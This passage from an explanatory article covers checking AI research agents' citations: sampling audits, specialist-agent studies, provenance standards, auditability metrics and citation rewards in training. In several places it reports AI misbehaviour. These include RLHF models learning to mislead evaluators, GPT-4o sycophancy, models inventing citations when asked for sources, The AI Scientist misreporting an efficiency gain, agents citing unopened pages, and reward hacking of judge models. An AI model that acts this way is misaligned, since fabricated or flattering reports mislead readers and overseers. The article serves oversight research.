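The chance that the 30 include at least one of the six hidden errors is 87%. To see why, imagine placing the errors one at a time among the 108 claims, 78 of which are outside the sample. The first error has a 78 in 108 chance of falling outside, the next has 77 in 107, and so on:

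78/108 × 77/107 × 76/106 × 75/105 × 74/104 × 73/103 = 0.13

If the council member catches only 60% of the errors they read, their chance of noticing at least one falls from 87% to about 67%. They would also recognize only about 20 of the 34 unsupported claims among the flagged claims.

By reading all 160 claims, the same person would catch 24 of the report's 40 unsupported ones, compared with about 21 under the plan. The extra 312 minutes would uncover between two and three more errors, at about two hours each. Much of that time would be better spent having a second person reread the decisive claims.

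The plan still has to cover every decisive claim, including those that passed. If six of the ten decisive claims are among the 108, reading them adds at most 24 minutes. Tracing a figure to its origin takes longer but is worth doing for some of them. Any decisive claim without a citation needs a separate search.

The 30 randomly chosen claims also help the council member decide whether to continue. If all 30 are sound and the reader has missed nothing, as many as eight unsupported claims could plausibly remain among the 108. One or two errors would be consistent with the checker's measured performance. Five errors would suggest about 18 unsupported claims among the 108, three times as many as expected, and the council member should then read the rest or stop relying on the checker.

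### Specialists checking alone and with an agent

The 60% catch rate is close to what *DeepFact* found among specialists. Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions in their own specialty. Three research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about verifying. The main test covered 15 reports, which implies only five specialists.

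The researchers hid claims with known answers among the specialists' work. They made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. For instance, they swapped the findings of two studies, changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300, or called one of several factors the primary one. For the rest, they picked narrow claims and confirmed that the cited source supported them. The specialists knew the work included hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay, which averaged about $30 an hour.

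Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Most of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have been accepting false claims. They caught between 53% of the planted errors, if they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, and 73%, if they judged none of them correctly.

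The specialists then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims independently. If its verdict differed from the current one, it submitted that verdict with evidence and reasons, and the specialist decided whether these were stronger than the existing case. The specialists did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers told them that specialists and agents both made mistakes. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

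The unaided round took 65.5% of the specialists' time. The number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. The researchers calculated that auditing a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%. Auditing half would have given 85.3%, and a quarter 76.2%. Someone short of time could therefore skip a quarter of the disagreements and lose little accuracy.

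The agent used in the second audit, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each one before giving a verdict. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final verdicts on 83.4% of the test claims and cost $1.16 per claim. The best earlier system agreed on 69.1% and cost $0.18 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced DeepFact-Eval's cost to $0.21 per claim and its agreement to 76.3%. With GPT-5, its agreement was 87.2%.

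At those December 2025 prices, checking all 200 claims in the bus report would cost $232 one at a time or about $42 in groups. But the 83.4% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers scored DeepFact-Eval against verdicts that its own proposals had helped shape.

### Persuasion or better evidence

The specialists' improvement on the hidden claims is real. The researchers had fixed the answers beforehand, so agreeing with an agent could raise a specialist's score only if the agent was right. The agents' persuasiveness could still explain part of the improvement, because it is less clear whether the specialists weighed the evidence or simply followed agents that were usually right.

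The published breakdown of decisions matches the first audit and converts into these numbers:

| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

If the specialists had adopted all the agent's verdicts, they would have scored 73%, the agent's own accuracy. They scored 80%, better than they or the agent had done alone, so they must have used some judgment. They resisted the agent in 19 of the 23 cases where it would have misled them. But none of them improved in cases where both they and the agent were wrong. When an agent shares the reader's mistake, there is no disagreement to audit.

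Deference may explain more of the gains in the second and third audits, for which Huang and colleagues give no such breakdown. Those audits used stronger agents, and blindly following a strong agent would already produce a good score. The specialists also had more time and another chance to think. No comparison group rechecked the same claims without an agent, so the study can't separate the effect of the agent's evidence from that of a second look. A better test would give one group extra time, another the agent's sources without its verdict, and another both.

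Other experiments suggest that explanations can weaken people's checking. In Irons and colleagues' study, the explanations cut the share of wrong answers people caught from 74% to 41%. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's fact-checks. Participants said the underlying evidence was their most useful source of information, but they used it less often when the system also gave a written explanation.

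Unlike these participants, the specialists in *DeepFact* knew the subject, had pay that depended on being right, and recorded their own verdict before seeing the agent's. These differences could protect against persuasion. The council member can copy at least the last one by writing down a verdict before looking at the checker's.

### Who pays for checking

One person's check can serve everybody who reads the same report, if they publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people read the bus report, and each would gain $2 on average from knowing whether the passenger figure is right. If the check costs $20, no reader has reason to do it alone, although the readers together would gain $2,000 from it.

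Even when a check is worth making for each reader, each would prefer that someone else did it. Suppose knowing the answer is worth $50 to every member of the council and finding out costs $20. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the members can't coordinate and all reason alike, each will check with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between checking and waiting. More readers can therefore make it less likely that anyone checks. The chance that nobody does is 16% with two members and 37% with 15, and it approaches 40% in a very large group.

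Scholarly peer review has a similar problem. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 reviewers of computing research. They checked citations selectively, concentrating on those behind important claims. They mentioned lack of time, and one considered checking the literature primarily the author's job. The researchers also examined the reviewing guidelines of six major conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

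Fang and colleagues describe what can happen when everyone relies on someone else to check a source. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotic drugs. More than 1,700 later works cite it, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations had acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. One widely known correction could have kept many later authors from repeating the mistake.

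The simplest remedy is to divide the work among the readers. Fifteen council members could each take 11 of the 160 cited claims, spend 44 minutes checking them, and sign their verdicts. They should quote the passage that supports each verdict. Because the whole council would rely on these verdicts, one member's mistake could mislead everyone, so at least two people should check each decisive claim. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%.

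It often makes more sense for the publisher to do the checking, because it can check once before anyone relies on the report. At four minutes each, KPMG could have checked the 45 citations in its withdrawn report in three hours. But a publisher that expects nobody to open the sources has little reason to spend even three hours checking them.

Game theorists study this conflict as an inspection game. Suppose careful checking costs a publisher $2,000 per report, exposure would cost it $50,000 in lost business, and an inspection of a careless report finds a serious error two thirds of the time. Carelessness stops paying if inspectors examine more than 6% of reports:

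2,000 ÷ (50,000 × 2/3) = 0.06

The publisher must not be able to predict which reports or claims the inspectors will check. If it knew that they read only the main conclusions, it could neglect everything else. Inspectors must also expose bad reports publicly, because the publisher is harmed little when a reader quietly throws one away.

If inspectors check reports only when it is worthwhile for them, the model reaches equilibrium where p × d × L equals c, with p now the chance that a report is careless. A larger penalty then lets inspectors check less often but doesn't reduce carelessness. Making checks easier does reduce it, because inspections become worthwhile at a lower rate of carelessness. A body that commits to inspecting slightly more than 6% of reports, whether or not each inspection is worthwhile, could in theory deter carelessness altogether.

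Some readers must check every statement themselves because they are personally responsible for it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of patient reports in 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything before taking responsibility for it.

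## Recording where each claim came from

Someone checking a claim often spends most of their time looking for the right page and passage. An agent can save them this work by keeping a provenance record, which lists the sources and steps that produced each claim. The record can also preserve facts that nobody could recover from the finished report, such as which pages the agent opened but didn't cite.

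### What a useful record contains

A record for one claim in the bus report might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Abolishing fares raised Eastmere's ridership by 21% within a year |
| Source | Evaluation of Eastmere's free buses, page 34 |
| Exact passage | "Trips rose by 21% in the first year. New routes account for half of the increase." |
| Saved copy | The whole PDF and its hash |
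| Time of access | 3 November 2026, 14:12 |
| Search that found it | "free buses ridership results" (ten results) |
| Opened but not cited | Two pages, including a newspaper article that gives the rise as 25% |
| Listed but not opened | Seven pages, including one titled "Free buses and car traffic: an evaluation" |
| Inference | Trips rose after fares ended, so ending fares caused the rise |
| Time of writing | 3 November 2026, 14:31 |

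With this record, the council member can see in under a minute that the passage supports only part of the claim. The agent credited free fares with the entire rise, but new routes produced half of it.

The saved copy and the time of access matter because web pages change. If Eastmere's council later corrects the 21% to 19%, a reader who opens the live page will wrongly conclude that the agent misread it. If the publisher prints the saved copy's hash in the report, readers can confirm later that nobody has altered the copy. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

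Recording the agent's searches and the pages it didn't open helps reveal omissions. In this example, the record shows that the agent saw the title of a relevant evaluation but didn't open it.

Software can write nearly all of these entries, because every search and page request passes through it. The inference is the hardest entry to trust, because only the model can supply it.

### What existing standards and tools attest

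The most general standard for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. For the bus report, the evaluation and the claim are entities, writing the report is an activity, and the research agent is an agent. A PROV record can state that the claim derives from the evaluation, but developers must add their own terms to record whether the evaluation supports or contradicts the claim.

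According to Dublin Core, a metadata organization, W3C published the twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013 and made four of them formal Recommendations. A Python library called prov already implements the model, so research agents could use it. Rasheed and colleagues write that current agents do not, although they mention PROV-AGENT, a project that adapts PROV to record agents' decisions.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard called Content Credentials for recording a file's history. The current version is 2.4 (C2PA, *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance*, 2026). Software collects statements about a file, such as how someone created or edited it, adds a hash of the content, and signs the bundle with a cryptographic key (C2PA, technical specification, 2026). Anyone can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

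Content Credentials began mainly with images and video, but PDFs can carry them too, and C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes how they can mark the paragraphs that an AI wrote and record the prompts used to generate them. A credential on the bus report could show that a particular research agent produced it on 3 November and that nobody has edited it since. This would help someone who received the report from a stranger.

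A C2PA credential would not tell readers whether buses took cars off the road. Under C2PA's principles, validation checks only whether the credential's statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. Taking a screenshot or exporting the file through the wrong program can also strip the credential. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that a file's recorded history is not always complete.

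Adoption of the C2PA standard is at an early stage. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme. C2PA's deployment guidance doesn't mention research agents. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls the standard promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A citation interface comes closer to what the council member needs. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer supplies documents, and Claude's answer includes the exact passages it cites and their positions, given as character numbers for plain text and page numbers for PDFs. Anthropic states that the feature cites only documents and locations that the developer supplied, which rules out invented sources.

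The feature cannot cite images, so a number that appears only in a chart can't have a citation. Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every value that Claude extracts, and does not support the feature in its Managed Agents interface. Anthropic's *Search results* describes how developers who build their own agents can pass in search results for Claude to cite by source and title.

OpenAI's citations also contain character positions, but these mark where the citation appears in the answer. A sample citation in OpenAI's deep research documentation has a web address, a title and two positions, but no passage from the page. A program can therefore tell which sentence a link belongs to, but someone still has to find the evidence on the page. Parallel, another web research service, uses the same format.

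According to OpenAI's developer guide, the output of its research models lists the searches they ran, the pages they opened and the text they looked for within pages. A quoted passage can't provide this information. A developer could save the list and compare it with the finished report to find pages that the agent opened but didn't cite.

Programs that rely on such data should check that each answer includes it. In *Deep Research agent*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's agent usually returned links and positions with its answers, but once, after 45 minutes, returned an answer with neither.

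Ordinary web links can also point to a passage. The writer adds a few of its words to the end of the address in a special format, and the reader's browser scrolls to and highlights them. This takes almost no effort and works well for short pages. If the publisher has changed the wording, the browser opens the page without highlighting anything, so a passage link doesn't replace a saved copy.

Systematic reviews are the best model for recording the search itself. Many medical reviewers follow PRISMA, a reporting guideline under which they are expected to publish the full search for each database, the date they last ran it, how many records they found, and how many they excluded and why. In the bus report, the agent could state that its 14 searches returned 140 pages, of which it opened 75 and cited 60, and give a reason for leaving out each of the 15 it opened but did not cite. Web search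 results change from day to day, so the agent would have to save the lists of results as well as the queries.

None of these tools shows by itself that a source supports a claim. For example, the bus report cites an evaluation for its false claim that most of Eastmere's new passengers used to drive, but the evaluation contradicts it.

| Tool | What it could correctly show about the false claim |
|---|---|
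| PROV | The agent derived the claim from the evaluation |
| C2PA | The agent produced the report, and nobody has altered it |
| Citation interface | The evaluation contains the words "most new passengers used to walk or cycle" |
| Passage link | Those words are still on the live page |
| Search report | The agent found the evaluation with its third search |

Even if all five entries are accurate, a person or an automated checker still has to compare the passage with the claim. The citation interface and the passage link make that comparison easy because they lead straight to the words that refute the claim.

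### Four measures of auditability

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which measures how easily others can audit a research agent's work. No standards body has adopted it. The proposal requires a record in the form of a graph. Each source, reasoning step and claim is a point, and labelled links show which points support, contradict or refine others. Every supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1.

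They define four measures:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims

provenance soundness = citations with a support score above a chosen threshold ÷ all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports ÷ all conflicts between the sources it retrieved

audit effort = minutes an expert spends checking a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample

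This small example reuses the five claims that illustrated citation recall and precision earlier. The support scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Claim | Cited sources and support scores | Complete path? |
|---|---|---|
| The town's fares brought in $2.4 million last year | Council accounts 0.96 | Yes |
| Eastmere abolished fares in 2022 | Evaluation 0.93; tourist guide 0.04 | Yes |
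| Ridership rose by 21% in Eastmere and 8% in neighbouring Northwick | Evaluation 0.45; Northwick bus statistics 0.40 | Yes |
| Most of Eastmere's new passengers used to drive | Evaluation 0.02 | Yes |
| The town's ticket machines will need replacing by 2029 | None | No |

Four of the five claims have a path to a source, so coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Two of the six citations score above 0.5, so soundness is 2 ÷ 6 = 33%. Suppose the retrieved sources conflict on two points, the size of Eastmere's rise and how its new passengers used to travel, and the report mentions only the first. Contradiction transparency is then 1 ÷ 2 = 50%. If an expert checks three of the claims in 3, 4 and 11 minutes, audit effort is 18 ÷ 3 = 6 minutes per claim.

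Rasheed and colleagues explain the soundness score of 0.25 in their example in two different ways. In a caption, they calculate it as one valid citation out of four, which follows the formula. In the text, they describe it as one claim in four with a complete path, but that would be coverage, and the example has only three claims.

The small case also exposes weaknesses in coverage and soundness. Coverage includes the false claim about drivers, because a path can be complete even if the source at its end contradicts the claim. Soundness counts both citations for the Eastmere and Northwick claim as failures, although the two sources together fully support it. Citation precision for the same claims was 67%, twice as high as soundness. Soundness will therefore make agents that combine evidence from several sources look worse than agents that copy one source at a time.

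Contradiction transparency is the most original of the measures and the easiest to distort. It counts only conflicts between sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent can improve its score by reading less and missing the evaluation that contradicts its conclusion. The formula also counts pairs of sources, so if six copies of the Millbrook press release disagreed with one survey, it would record six conflicts.

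Audit effort is the measure that matters most to a busy reader. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, without rerunning anything. If the effort of generating claims is measured by the agent's running time, the test becomes harder to pass as agents get faster. At six minutes each, the bus report's 200 claims would take 20 hours to check, while an agent might write the report in half an hour. It makes more sense to compare the checking time with the time a person would need to do the research from scratch.

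They also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This would save the expert's time, but an agent could lower the count by leaving steps out of its record.

### Minimal passages in a user study

A record is more useful if the passage in it is short. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a tool that searches for the fewest sentences from which a model still gives the same answer. The researchers work with journalists who are extracting officers' names from more than 3,500 police cases and who often review whole documents by hand to check a model's answers.

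BLIP divides a document into blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It keeps enough of the top blocks for the model to reproduce its answer, then deletes sentences from them as long as the answer stays the same. On five sets of questions, the remaining text averaged between 3% and 11% of the document. Finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. Asking three models which sentences their answers came from was much less reliable, since the sentences they returned reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

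Eight people then tried BLIP on police, legal, scientific and financial documents. For each document they reviewed one answer with BLIP's passage, one with ordinary retrieved text (up to 5% of the document or 500 tokens, whichever was smaller) and one with no passage.

| | BLIP's passages | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.75 | 3.1 |
| Right amount of information | 82% | About 21% |

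Participants without a passage searched for keywords instead. They typically tried two searches and skimmed about 18 matches. Some participants wanted the key words in long passages highlighted.

The difference in ratings is large, but the study had only eight participants and didn't measure whether BLIP's passages helped them judge answers correctly. That matters because material meant to help readers can make them worse at catching errors, as the AI explanations did in Irons and colleagues' experiment.

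A minimal passage can also reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year of a scientific paper, where a passage from the reference list gives the same year for a different paper. If a question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the minimal passage could be just the number 3. If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find a passage that reproduces the wrong answer.

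A bigger danger for research reports is that BLIP could remove qualifiers. A model needs only the sentence with the 21% to answer how much ridership rose in Eastmere, so BLIP would delete the next sentence, about the new routes. A provenance record should therefore include the sentences around the passage, with the essential words highlighted.

### Objections to keeping records

One objection to keeping these records is the cost. Storing copies of 60 sources at two megabytes each would cost less than a cent a month, but building and checking a graph takes more computation. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated graph checks take milliseconds per claim and that checking by hand afterwards can easily cost more than generating the report. Their evidence that graphs can save money comes mainly from systems that use them as an agent's memory, so it doesn't establish what an audit record would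 cost. A developer could limit the expense by keeping a basic log for every claim and a full graph only for the conclusions and the claims that support them.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because searches can reveal what someone is planning. If the council member's agent searched for the cost of dismissing ticket inspectors, publishing the record could cause alarm before the council had decided anything. Some customers also have agreements that the AI company will store none of their data. OpenAI's background mode, which the company recommends for long research tasks, keeps responses for about ten minutes and is incompatible with such agreements.

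C2PA lets people remove sensitive statements from a file's history, but the signed record must declare the removal. The bus report's publisher could similarly release a version of its record with some searches blacked out and give the full record to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If the publisher also released a hash of the full record on the day the report came out, the auditor could confirm that they had received the same record. Without an auditor, the publisher could easily hide an inconvenient evaluation by removing it from the record.

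Records can also be fabricated or written after the fact. A signature and a trusted timestamp show that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but a false record can have both. The best protection is to have software outside the model's control write each entry as the event happens. The times can then expose some citations that the agent added later. If the agent wrote the claim about Eastmere at 14:31 and first retrieved the evaluation at 14:50, the claim came from somewhere else. If the agent retrieved the evaluation before writing the claim, showing that it used the evaluation would still require a test that alters the source.

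Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs of an agent's actions are not enough because they don't record why it drew a conclusion. They cite The AI Scientist, an automated research system that tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation. The system still reported better efficiency, and outside evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had gone wrong.

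A graph with reasoning steps would probably have made the mismatch easier to find. But the same model would write those steps, and it could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the conclusion. The stated inference is still useful because a reader can check whether the conclusion follows. For example, "Trips rose after fares ended, so ending fares caused the rise" is a bad argument even if it accurately describes how the agent reached its conclusion.

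Most readers won't read the records, given how seldom they open even the cited pages, but a program can check the records of all 160 cited claims. It can search each saved copy for the quoted passage, flag sources that the agent cited without opening, and list relevant pages that the agent opened but ignored. These checks need little or no judgment from a language model. Singha Roy and colleagues found two models that did not open most of the pages they cited, which a simple comparison of logs and citations would have flagged.

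Records also make automated support checks more reliable, because the checker doesn't have to fetch a page that may block it or guess which part of an 80-page evaluation the agent relied on. It should still read the text around the recorded passage in the saved copy.

Paid auditors could benefit even more, since their time is expensive. Suppose an auditor earns $45 an hour and checks 30 random claims in a report. If a good record reduces the average check from ten minutes to four, the audit costs $90 instead of $225. In the earlier example, inspecting slightly more than 6% of reports was enough to make carelessness unprofitable for a publisher. Averaged over all reports, inspections at that rate would cost about $5.40 per report with records and $13.50 without them.

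The saving of six minutes is a guess. An experimenter could measure it by giving auditors the same claims, some of them false, with and without records, and comparing the time they take and the errors they catch. Readers gain little from an audit they never hear about, so the publisher should print the result at the top of the report, for example that an outside auditor checked 30 randomly chosen claims and found two without support.

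## How training can reward checkable reports over persuasive ones

Inspections and provenance records deal with one report at a time, but a developer can also use reinforcement learning to change how the agent writes. The agent answers the same question several times, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Often the scoring rule is a second model that has learned from thousands of human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If people prefer reports that look well sourced, the agent can gain more reward by adding links than by reading the Eastmere evaluation to the end.

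### What raters prefer

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and picked the better answer. In seven weeks they gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from users in 136 countries. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win more often, with coefficients of 0.33 for length and 0.21 for number of citations, where zero means no association.

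For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win, and so were answers with more irrelevant ones, by nearly the same amount (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a lead of one unit in either kind of citation, on the researchers' normalized scale, would correspond to winning about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear association with winning.

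These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also have been better in ways the analysis did not account for. But they fit the experiments described earlier, in which random or broken links raised trust. A reward model trained on such votes would get little signal for distinguishing a citation that supports a claim from one that only appears beside it.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, to vote on scientific answers and gave them an hour of training. Their votes favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and went against answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039).

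In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, which is zero if every citation goes to one source and rises as citations spread evenly over more sources. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its lead in diversity was one standard deviation larger, but 3.5 points less likely to win if its lead in the number of citations was one standard deviation larger.

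That seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient for citation count in the original analysis. The likely explanation is that Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so their figure measures the effect of extra citations that add no new sources. Readers may well tire of seeing the same paper cited after every sentence.

A smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, made by people who had doctorates or were working towards them, showed the same pattern more strongly, with 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. These raters also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Diversity is still a poor measure of independent evidence. The six pages that repeat the Millbrook press release would have an entropy of 2.6 bits, although they all have the same origin.

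The gap between the public and the researchers could reflect other differences between the two platforms as well as the obvious difference in expertise. The researchers asked about scientific literature. SciArena also gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed bold text and bullet points, which left fewer superficial differences to sway a vote. Hou and colleagues note that raters in both scientific datasets could open the cited sources. Finding out what matters most would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and non-experts, with the supporting passages visible to half of each group.

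Replacing the raters with language models does not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. On the smaller dataset, none clearly penalized mismatched citations as people did. When the researchers shuffled the web addresses in a reference list so that titles no longer matched their links, preference for that answer fell by only two to four points. Changing publication years to random wrong ones had a larger effect than changing them to future years, even though no careful reader would accept a future year. A reward from such a judge could teach an agent to produce tidy reference lists whose links lead to the wrong pages.

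A developer who wants votes to reflect whether the sources support a report's claims can show raters the relevant passage beside each claim and ask whether it backs the claim before asking which answer is better. This costs more per vote, but 1,000 votes from people who have read the passages serve the council member better than 10,000 votes for reports that look well researched.

### When approval makes errors more convincing

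Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when human approval shapes the reward. Their evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, after training they were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

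A public example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Invented citations could arise in the same way, since a rater who doesn't open the sources can't tell an invented one from a real one. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model, which prevents a researcher from picking whichever result looks best afterwards.

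The study used 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. Some asked for famous works, some for obscure but real ones, and some for works that do not exist. Twelve models answered each question from memory under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. The models came from three families, each tested at four stages: the base model, which has only learned to continue text; the model after it learned to imitate sample answers; the model after training on preferences; and the finished version.

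Asking for sources made the later-stage models invent citations far more often. An estimated 34% of their answers contained an invented citation when the prompt did not mention sources, and 74% did when it asked for them. The rate was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. In the first three base models, asking for sources lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, but these models seldom cited anything, so the low rate does not show that they were more careful. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for sources.

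Naboulsi had also predicted that later training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Instead, fabrication rose steeply for all three kinds of question, and the prediction still failed when three more models were added. Most of the rise came when the models learned to imitate sample answers, before any training on preferences. This is evidence that preference rewards are not the only cause, although the sample answers may have come from models trained to please.

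Naboulsi also tested whether a careless evaluator would favour the finished models. The test used a simple scorer trained on the number of citations and how plausible their format, authors and journals looked, but not on whether they existed. It scored the finished model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties. The scorer was therefore rewarding the number of citations and gave almost no extra credit to fakes that looked more scholarly.

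Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven". Models that have learned to follow instructions might invent citations simply because someone asked for them. The absolute fabrication rates are also uncertain, because the automated judge's most common error was to call real works fabricated. Models that can search may behave differently. A decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with a reward that counts citations and the other with a reward that checks whether they exist. If only the first copy invented more sources, that would show that the citation-counting reward caused the increase.

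### How a citation reward works

A developer can avoid some of these problems by rewarding support directly. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this for a small research agent with eight billion parameters. Its citations point to snippets that its searches returned, so a program can look up exactly what each one refers to. The citation part of the reward works like this:

1. A language model extracts the claims from the answer, with the snippets cited for each.
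2. A judge reads all the snippets for a claim together. The claim's recall score is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim scores 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does.
3. The judge also gives the claim a precision score of 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they are not. An uncited claim scores 1.
4. A program combines the two scores into F1, which is 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision), and averages F1 over all claims. If recall and precision are both 0, F1 is 0.
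5. The program calculates validity, the share of cited snippets that the agent actually retrieved. An answer without citations has a validity of 0.

The reward is then

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × validity

Here it is for the five claims from the bus report used earlier to illustrate recall and precision, assuming that the agent retrieved every source it cites:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
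|---|---|---|---|
| The town's fares brought in $2.4 million last year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eastmere abolished fares in 2022 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridership rose by 21% in Eastmere and 8% in Northwick | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most of Eastmere's new passengers used to drive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The town's ticket machines will need replacing by 2029 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.6, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. The claim about Eastmere and Northwick gets full credit because the judge reads the snippets together.

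Other features of the formula are less helpful. Precision here measures only whether the combined snippets are relevant, so citing the useless tourist guide for the year 2022 does not lower the agent's score. The evaluation contradicts the claim about drivers, but the formula penalizes it the same as a source that doesn't address the claim. An answer still scores 0.4 if all its citations are real snippets but none of them supports its claims.

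The bigger weakness is that the agent chooses which claims to make. Suppose one report contains ten trivial claims, such as the year Eastmere abolished fares, each with a sound citation. Its F1 and validity are both 1, so it earns the maximum reward of 1.0. Another report takes on the contested evidence about how new passengers used to travel. Some of its claims have only partial support, and its average F1 is 0.8. With perfect validity it earns

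0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88

The council member needs the second report, but an agent trained on this reward alone would learn to write the first. The formula also doesn't penalize a report for leaving out evidence without saying so, because omitted evidence never becomes a claim.

### Adding a reward for coverage

DR Tulu and a later agent, DeepRubric, therefore use the citation score as only part of the reward. The main part comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to the particular question should meet. For example, a rubric might require the bus report to state how Eastmere's new passengers used to travel.

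An agent can easily satisfy a vague rubric without doing the research, so Shao and colleagues gave web search results to the model that writes the rubric's criteria. Without a search, 22% of the criteria named a specific fact or detail that the answer should contain, compared with 56% with a search. During training, the model also compared the agent's latest answers and wrote new criteria to separate good answers from bad ones. If the agent began copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation score, for example, a new criterion could penalize copying.

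After this training, citation precision on a test of scientific questions rose from 65% to 91%, and citation recall from 52% to 72%. It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two after 650 steps and switched off the citation reward in one branch. By step 1,300, the branch without the reward averaged 61.2 across four tests, and the branch with it averaged 60.6. The rubric seems to have been enough to sustain progress after the split. But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it from the start.

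A version of the model that skipped the initial stage of imitating good answers earned a higher reward during training than the main version but did much worse on outside tests. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce what the particular judge model used in training scored highly. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that reports are improving, and developers need a different judge model, or people, to check.

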